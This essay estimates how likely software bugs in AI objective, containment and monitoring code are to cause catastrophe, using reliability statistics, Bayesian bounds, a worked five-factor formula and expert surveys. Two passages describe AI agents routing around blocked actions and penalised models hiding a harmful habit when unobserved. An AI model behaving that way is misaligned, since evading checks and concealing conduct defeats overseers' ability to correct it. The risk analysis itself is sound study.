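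The largest failure on record is also a weaker limit on future failures than it looks. If the process doesn't change, the next 50 failures are as likely as the last 50 to include the largest of all 100, so the chance of a new record is one half. With an exponent of 1, a failure that breaks the record has a 10% chance of being at least ten times as large as the old one. With an exponent of 0.5, it has a 10% chance of being at least 100 times as large.

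The difficulty is finding the exponent. The only failures in the table that killed more than 100 people at once are the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 189 and 157. A standard formula divides the number of events by the sum of the logarithms of their sizes relative to the threshold:

α = 2 / (ln 1.89 + ln 1.57) ≈ 1.8

With only two events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5. If we keep the rate of one event every ten years, the low end implies a yearly rate of about 3 in 1,000 for failures that kill over a billion people, and the high end implies less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Even this interval is too narrow, because the two crashes had the same cause and are hardly independent.

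A longer list of accidents would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't justify extending the power law to much larger events, which is valid only if the same process produces both small and large ones. An airliner crash can't kill many more people than those on board and those the aircraft hits. The Therac-25 could harm only one patient at a time. To kill a billion people, a software failure would have to work through something else, such as a war that starts after a false warning, and we can't estimate how often that might happen from the frequency of air crashes. The figures of 1 in 100 million and 3 in 100,000 show how much depends on the assumption, but neither should be used in an estimate as a measured value.

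### Which past failures to compare with

A base rate's reliability depends on its reference class, the group of past cases chosen as comparable. Serious harm is extraordinarily rare across all software in use, but more common in software that controls dangerous equipment. Software connected to nuclear weapons has had several alarming failures but no catastrophe. None of these classes contains a system like a highly capable AI.

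The record of past software failures may be too reassuring because ordinary software doesn't pursue goals. Ariane 5's computer steered the rocket off course because it received meaningless numbers, not because the crash served some goal. Knight's servers kept sending orders until somebody stopped them, and they couldn't look for another way into the market. When the circuits in a Therac-20 blocked the beam, the software didn't try to bypass them. An AI agent trained to complete tasks might treat a blocked action as an obstacle to get around.

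Ordinary software doesn't adapt to correction. After engineers fixed the Therac-25's quick-edit bug, it could not come back in a subtler form. If developers penalise an AI model for a harmful habit, the model may drop the habit, or it may learn to show it only when nobody is checking. Safeguards with a good record against faults that don't change may therefore do worse against a system that responds to them. How much worse is uncertain, because many failures of current AI systems, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests, still look like ordinary software failures.

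In other ways the record is too alarming. People write inquiry reports about disasters and remember them for decades, but nobody investigates a year in which a grid's alarms worked. The failures in the table are there because they are famous, so we can't use the share that killed people to estimate how often software failures kill. The Therac-20 blew fuses for years before a physicist looked into it, and he did so only because he had heard about deaths on the Therac-25. Presumably many similar failures hurt nobody and went unreported.

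Past accidents have also led to better protection. AECL eventually added hardware locks to the Therac-25, and the Ariane inquiry recommended testing with real equipment and realistic flight data. A rate based on old accidents could therefore overstate the danger of systems whose designers learned from those accidents. But this would apply to AI systems only if AI companies adopted comparable protection.

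The most relevant comparison is probably software that people have recently changed or put to a new use. The Therac-25 reused routines from older machines that had different safeguards. Ariane 5 used Ariane 4's code on a faster trajectory. The Patriot's designers expected it to defend against aircraft and move every few hours, but the Army left it running for days to defend against missiles. Knight reused a setting that still had its old meaning on one server. In each case the software had worked, or at least done no harm, until the conditions around it changed.

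For this reason, failure rates from mature aviation software probably underestimate the failure rate of AI software. An airliner's control software may stay nearly the same for years while its operators fly millions of hours with it. AI companies replace their models every few months and often reuse reward code, tests and monitors that they wrote for less capable models. Much of their software is therefore always in its early period of use, which is when Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX failed.

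## What a record without catastrophe can show

No software bug has yet caused a global catastrophe. How reassuring that is depends on how many chances there have been for such a catastrophe and whether future chances will resemble past ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose every training run has the same unknown probability p of ending in catastrophe, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long safe record would be a remarkable piece of luck, so we can set aside any value of p that gives the record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains satisfies

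(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three says that if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n per trial. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without any deaths. After 100 training runs without a catastrophe, the upper bound is about 3% per run. Lowering it to one in a million would require about 3 million such runs.

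The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Someone who expected the new agent to be roughly similar would get an upper bound of 0.11% and a best estimate of 0.022% from the same 167 patients.

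Using the upper bound as the estimate can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% with the best estimate of that rate. An AI developer who assumed a high rate of false alarms "to be safe" would likewise underestimate the chance that an alarm was real.

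### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

At aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, a single copy of a program would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before it failed. To show with 95% confidence that a program meets the target, testers would need to run it for three times as long without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure in a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They can rarely afford more than ten.

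Engineers have tried to get around this problem by recording how fast the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then projecting the trend. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% by the time programmers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimated testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

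During tests of one command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute such slow progress to a pattern Adams found at IBM, where the bugs that caused errors most often were found first, and about a third of all bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

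Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a period without failures shows by itself. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and we had no idea of its failure rate beforehand, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. British nuclear regulators had already accounted for this limit in their guidelines, which never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed better protection had to have separate safeguards.

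AI companies can run far more copies of a system than aircraft makers can. A million copies of a model accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks, which is enough to measure quite rare faults if somebody notices them. This doesn't help much with catastrophes, because more copies also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If a million copies run for a year without causing a catastrophe, that is one clean year, and it would still take about 3 million of them to show that the risk at that scale is below one in a million per year.

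### What prior evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a program before they test it. They may know that the code is short, or that the same team has written reliable programs before. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities as results come in.

Nobody can justify a complete prior. An assessor might have good reasons to be 90% sure that a failure rate is below some value, but no idea how to spread the other 10% over higher values. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs the assessor can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers every prior that fits those beliefs and works out which one gives the worst result after the tests.

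Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the probability of catastrophe is below one in a billion per run, and 100 runs then go well. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief all sits at a failure probability of about 1%. A much higher probability would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would do less harm. At 1%, a system has a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs, so the chance that the next run fails is about

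(0.1 × 0.01 × 0.37) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.04%

Someone who began with no idea of the failure rate would put it at about 1% after the same 100 runs, so the prior evidence has lowered the estimate a lot. But to reach one in a million with those runs, the assessor would have had to start out about 99.97% sure. An assessor can only end up very confident by starting out very confident, and that initial confidence has to come from something other than the record. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion with a different kind of prior.

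Salako and Muhammad's calculation also assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and is independent of the others. They cite earlier work by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from this assumption had a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if prior evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated, further clean runs can eventually reduce an assessor's conservative confidence. The worst-case explanation for a very long clean record may then be that the system falls slightly short of the requirement but succeeds in long streaks.

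### Why AI systems are a harder case

Successive AI models aren't repeats of one experiment. Developers change the model, the data and the reward code between generations, so the most they can usually claim is that the same general method has worked before. Littlewood and Strigini examine this kind of claim. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about its success rate beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is

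(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If a company's last 20 models were safe, this formula gives a probability of 21/22 that the next one will be too, which leaves a 4.5% chance that it won't be. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably too optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in important ways, and engineers have no good measure of how similar two programs are.

Makers of mechanical products often build trust by changing little at a time and using each version long enough to collect statistics on it. AI companies release a new model every few months, with larger changes and less time to collect statistics on each one.

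The larger problem is that most past systems, including GPT-2, were too weak to cause a catastrophe. If only five of 100 clean runs produced a system capable of causing one, the 95% upper bound for such systems is 45%, not 3%. If none did, the record sets no upper bound. Some 2026 models have broken into real organisations' networks, so it is less clear that they are too weak, but there have been few of them and they haven't been in use for long.

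The record is more useful for testing theories that predict smaller accidents. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) suggest comparing a risk estimate with the lesser, more common disasters it implies. Nobody has seen bugs in today's models regularly kill thousands of people, which is evidence against a theory that predicts such accidents, but not against one on which the danger begins only above some level of capability.

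Extinction raises a further difficulty because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back will find that people survived, however high the risk was. This problem arose when physicists assessed whether a particle collider called RHIC might destroy the Earth. They argued that it was safe partly because natural collisions, many of them more energetic, had never done so. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because observers on a surviving planet would see the same history even if most planets had been destroyed. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

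Survivorship bias probably matters little for software bugs, because it hides only disasters that leave no observers. We would certainly know about a bug that had killed a billion people. If AI systems had repeatedly come close to causing extinction, we would also expect to see many serious accidents that people survived. And the absence of extinction was never strong evidence of safety, because so few past systems could have caused it.

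### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since the record can't establish a very low probability of catastrophe, anyone who claims one needs an argument for it, such as an analysis of how the system works. Ord and colleagues point out that the resulting figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability we want is

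P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed the risk of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a smaller calculated risk would make almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if there is one, the overall probability would still be one in a million. The correction hardly affects large probabilities, and might turn 10% into 10.001%, but it affects the lowest estimate in the 2020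 forum thread, which was under one in a million. That estimate relied on an argument about blank-slate systems that doesn't fit current models.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the best journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. One calculation in RHIC's safety case had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in the argument. Software bugs can also cause such flaws. In one case, a data-processing mistake inverted the handedness of molecules, much like a flipped sign, and researchers had to retract five prominent papers on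 protein structure.

The weak point of the correction is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, which is itself a guess. With the other two inputs unchanged, the answer depends almost entirely on it:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this number should be. Their formula therefore shows that the report hasn't justified one in a billion, but it doesn't show that one in a million is correct. They argue that uncertainty is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because when a calculated risk is already one in a billion, almost any other plausible value is higher.

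*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough numbers in general. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to rely on either, and people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgement because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to guess when a decision can't wait, but it doesn't make the guess more accurate.

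A developer can replace part of the guess by arguing separately about what would happen if the first argument failed. Physicists did this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black hole would quickly decay. If one didn't, they argued, it would also be unable to lose its electric charge, which it would have to do to be dangerous. They argued that even a stable, uncharged black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or be a kind that would already have destroyed stars astronomers can still see. For an AI system, the first argument might be that the reward has the right sign, and the second that a model trained on a reversed reward would have no access to anything dangerous. The second argument adds little if both rely on results from the same faulty test program.

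## A worked estimate of the probability

We can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly from the record so far, so we have to multiply together a number for each of the five steps from bug to catastrophe. Some of these numbers are based on data and others are guesses. The calculation shows how much the answer depends on each.

### The formula and its inputs

Let N be the number of bugs that programmers write into the code that sets an AI system's objectives, contains it or monitors it. A share r of these bugs survives review and testing. A share c of the survivors leads to capable, harmful behaviour, either by changing the model or by disabling a safeguard that would have stopped it. People fail to notice a share m of those cases until it is too late, and each remaining case has a probability k of ending in catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophic bugs per system is

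λ = N × r × c × m × k

If the bugs act independently, the chance that a system has no catastrophic bug is e^(−λ), so the probability of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−λ)

When λ is small, P is almost the same number. If λ is 0.075, for example, P is 0.072.

Anything else that has to go wrong, such as a password left where the system can find it, is part of k. The formula therefore counts every bug that triggers a catastrophe, even one that would have been harmless in a better-run company.

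Defect densities give a rough idea of N. Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant code is 50,000 lines long. It would contain about 30 bugs at the density Coverity's tool found in open-source code (0.61 defects per thousand lines), 100 by the rule of thumb for good software, and 1,250 by the one for standard software. Coverity's density comes from code whose developers had already removed some of the bugs, so multiplying it by r counts part of the review twice and makes the estimate too low.

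The evidence on r is also imprecise. A value of 0.1 means checks remove 90% of bugs, which may be realistic for ordinary mistakes but is probably optimistic for bugs that could cause a catastrophe. Even the Space Shuttle's checks between release and flight apparently caught only about half of the most serious errors.

The other three inputs are based on judgement. Experiments with faulty rewards have produced capable, harmful models, but the researchers chose the faults, so we can't infer what share of accidental bugs would do the same. m has to cover harm that people notice but can't stop in time, as at Knight Capital, and nobody has measured that for AI systems. There are no data on k because no bug has caused a catastrophe.

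The table gives three sets of inputs. The last column shows the range of results, per million systems, when one input varies between its low and high values and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Catastrophes per million systems if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, bugs written | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.3 to 10 |
| r, share surviving review and tests | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 3 |
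| c, share giving capable, harmful behaviour | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 to 5 |
| m, share unnoticed until too late | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 10 |
| k, chance of catastrophe | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 to 50 |
| All inputs together | about 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million | about 7% | 0.0001 to 72,000 |

These cases show how sensitive the result is to its inputs and are not findings about real AI systems. The high result is nearly a billion times the low one. The input k has the most influence, and it is the only one with no data. Halving the number of bugs in a company's code would halve the estimate, but two reasonable people could easily disagree about k by a factor of a hundred.

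We can partly check the cases by examining what they imply before the last step. In the central case, ten bugs survive review in each system, and one system in ten has a bug that leads to capable, harmful behaviour. In one system in a thousand, people notice such a bug too late. Nothing in the public record clearly contradicts these figures.

The high case implies that each system has 15 bugs that lead to capable, harmful behaviour, and that people notice an average of 1.5 of them too late. If that were right, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within ten systems, and 40 safe systems in a row would be enough to reject the high case at the 95% level. AI companies have released more than 40 models without a catastrophe, so the high case can't describe the models of the past few years, though it could still describe much more powerful ones.

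In the low case, only about one system in 1,100 has a bug that leads to capable, harmful behaviour, which seems too few. The reversed reward of 2019 and the outdated instructions in Grok both left a working model that behaved badly, and those are only the cases that companies made public. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many systems to count. A result of 1 in 10 billion is also so low that even a small chance of a flaw in the argument would matter more than the estimate itself.

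### Why the average is higher than the central value

Combining the extreme values of all five inputs exaggerates the range, because someone unsure about them is unlikely to be far off in the same direction on every one.

A more realistic approach is to give each input a probability distribution. Suppose each input is lognormal, so its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude. Each input's true value then has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of about three of its central value. If the errors in the five inputs are independent, 95% of the results fall between about 6 in a billion and 1.6 in 10,000. Only about one result in 150,000 is at least as high as the high case.

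The median of these results is still one in a million, but the mean is much higher. For a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the two is

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the product:

σ = ln 10 × √(5 × 0.5²) ≈ 2.57

The ratio is therefore about 27, and the mean is about 1 in 36,000. For example, if the risk were equally likely to be 1 in 100 million, 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, the middle value would be 1 in a million, but the mean would be about 1 in 30,000 because nearly all of it comes from the highest value.

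For most decisions the mean is more useful than the median, because it gives the expected number of catastrophes. But it depends heavily on the assumed spread of the inputs, which is also a judgement. If each input had a standard deviation of a third of an order of magnitude, the mean would be only about four times the median.

The errors in the inputs may not be independent either. A company in a hurry may write more bugs, review them less carefully and monitor its models badly, so high values of N, r and m would tend to occur together. That would make extreme results more common and raise the mean further.

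### Shared failure and accumulation

The central case assumes that a bug that gets past review is no more likely than any other to get past monitoring. But an AI company's safeguards may miss the same bugs, just as separately written programs have failed on the same inputs.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that review and monitoring both fail completely for a given system, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty code. In that case r and m are both 1, and λ rises from one in a million to

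100 × 1 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.001

The overall probability is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

This is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the central case. The 1% is a guess, but even a chance of 1 in 1,000 would make the risk roughly double that of the central case.

The possibility of shared failure also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the chance of a shared failure lowers the total risk by about 45%, while halving the share of bugs that get past a company's ordinary review lowers it by less than 5%. This is because most of the risk comes from the rare cases in which review does nothing.

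Risks that look negligible for one system add up over many. If each of 1,000 systems has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 0.1%. At 1.1 in 100,000 per system, it is about 1.1%. If only 50 systems are powerful enough to count, the central case gives 1 in 20,000. These estimates assume the inputs stay the same, but k would probably rise as developers give more capable systems more access to the world.

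### Comparison with the guesses of 2020

The lowest estimate in the 2020 forum thread, under one in a million, assumes that the objective has already been reversed. It therefore leaves out the first two steps and isn't directly comparable to the central case, though the numbers look similar.

In the central case, a bug that has survived review has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe (c × m × k). If it has also led to capable, harmful behaviour, the chance is 1 in 100,000 (m × k). The chance for a reversed objective is between the two, because that bug may or may not leave the system capable. The sceptical participant's figure is therefore compatible with the central inputs.

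The participant's estimate of 1 in 30,000 seems to have been for an outcome worse than extinction, so comparing it with the central case requires assuming what share of catastrophes are that bad. If the share is one in a hundred, a number that no data support either, the central case gives 1 in 100 million per system, about 3,000 times lower than the participant's estimate. But the participant may have meant the risk from all future systems together. Over 1,000 systems, the central case gives 1 in 100,000, which is only about three times lower. Most of the apparent disagreement could therefore arise because the participant didn't say whether the estimate was per system or for all systems.

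### Estimates of AI risk from all causes

Researchers' estimates of the total risk from AI are far higher than the central-case estimate. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of those invited responded, and the survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies.

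Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%, and concludes that the field has no consensus for outsiders to rely on. In the 2023 round, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a similar split in a recent poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk by 2050 at 60% to 80%, some respondents thought it low, and others said too little was known to estimate it.

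The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about a more clearly defined event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert puts the chance of this at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1% and 10%.

None of these numbers can serve as a base rate for bugs. A base rate is how often something has happened in a defined group of cases, and no such catastrophe has happened. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10% to 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that he also said anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports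 that in September 2026 he called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while insisting that nobody knows how to estimate it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Her objection also applies to k in the formula, since no experiment could show that its value of 0.001 is wrong. It applies much less to N and r, because a company can plant bugs in its own code and count how many its reviewers find.

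The surveys also cover many causes unrelated to bugs. Someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or a model might learn a dangerous goal from code that works exactly as its programmers intended. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* separates some of these causes. Its scenario model puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 12% if AGI arrives by 2070, and half of that, about 6%, comes from people losing control of an AI system. The central case in this section gives 0.1% over 1,000 systems, so bugs would account for about a sixtieth of the 6%. That share isn't absurd, but nobody has measured it.

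In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and 88% of answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Only 1% gave organisational failures, the category that includes catastrophic accidents at AI companies. But a bug could belong to either category, since loss of control included systems that pursue flawed objectives. Kauk also thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, which would mean their answers aren't independent evidence on causes.

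Experts expect errors to cause smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. These errors would often be mistakes an AI system makes in other software, rather than bugs in its own training or safeguards.

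The definition of a catastrophe also varies between surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. But the examples of catastrophic outcomes included financial losses above $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold than global disaster.

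Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, comes closer to a real base rate for AI takeover or extinction. He collects past events that such an outcome might resemble and uses them to set a starting probability, which he encourages readers to adjust by judgement. The problem with a similar exercise for bugs would be that past software disasters have been limited by what the software controlled.

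Estimates of the total risk are more useful as an upper limit, because the risk from bugs can't exceed the risk from all causes. If we accept the figure of 10% by 2100, the high case can apply to one system at most, since two would give a risk of about 14%. The central case stays well below the limit, even with shared failure and 1,000 systems.

### Whether a one-in-a-million risk should guide action

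One objection to acting on such small probabilities comes from a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use godlike powers to torture a vast number of people if the victim refuses. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number of people so large that the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its tiny probability) outweighs the loss of five dollars. Most people think paying would be absurd, although it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with the arithmetic. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God.

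A tiny chance of an outcome far worse than extinction seems to have the same structure as the mugger's claim. The most sceptical participant in the 2020 thread said they would give that claim a probability of about one in a million if forced to choose a number, and still wouldn't pay. On this view, a one-in-a-million estimate alone is not enough to change how anyone develops AI.

Another participant thought the reason people refuse to pay the mugger is that giving in to threats invites more of them. A bug doesn't threaten anyone, so the intuition shouldn't carry over. The sceptic replied that they also rejected Pascal's wager, where nobody is trying to exploit them. A better answer is that a reversed reward has already happened, whereas no mugger has ever demonstrated godlike powers. But the estimate is small mainly because of the steps after review, where the evidence is much weaker.

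The case for some precautions doesn't need enormous stakes at all. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so if the catastrophe in the central case killed everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 8,300 per system. Suppose a check costs $100,000 and removes 1% of the risk, and we value each life at $1 million, which is well below the figure that US regulators use. The check is worth its cost if the risk per system is above

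100,000 / (0.01 × 8,300,000,000 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1.2 in a billion

The central case is about 800 times this threshold, but the low case falls below it. A long pause in development that cost $50 billion and removed half the risk would have a higher threshold, about 1.2 in 100,000. The central case is one-twelfth of that, but comes very close to it when shared failure is included. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, both thresholds would be ten times higher.

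Pascal's mugging is a more serious objection once the calculation includes future generations or outcomes worse than death. The stakes then have no obvious limit, so almost any precaution seems worthwhile at almost any probability. Someone who distrusts that conclusion can still accept the inexpensive check, because the risk to people alive today is enough to justify it.

Counting future generations also makes the case for reducing existential risk stronger when the risk is lower, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, which presents a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century from all other causes, it will last about five more centuries on average, so preventing one catastrophe saves relatively little. At 0.1% per century, it will last about a thousand centuries on average, and removing a one-in-a-million bug risk would save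 200 times as much expected future. On this model, people who think that AI will probably kill everyone anyway have less reason to worry about rare bugs.

Many arguments for caution about AI rely on much higher probabilities. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. The central estimate for one system is 10,000 times lower. With shared failure and 1,000 systems, the total reaches about 1%, but only if developers build that many sufficiently powerful systems in ten years.

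Work on bugs also takes people away from work on other risks. If bugs account for a sixtieth of the risk of losing control, a team would have to remove 60% of the bug risk to reduce the total by 1%. That could still be a good use of time where the fix is easy. Checking that a good answer earns a higher reward than a bad one takes little work and also catches ordinary mistakes, so a developer would have reason to do it even if the chance of catastrophe were zero. It would be much harder to justify moving a large research team from studying dangerous goals to searching for reversed signs.
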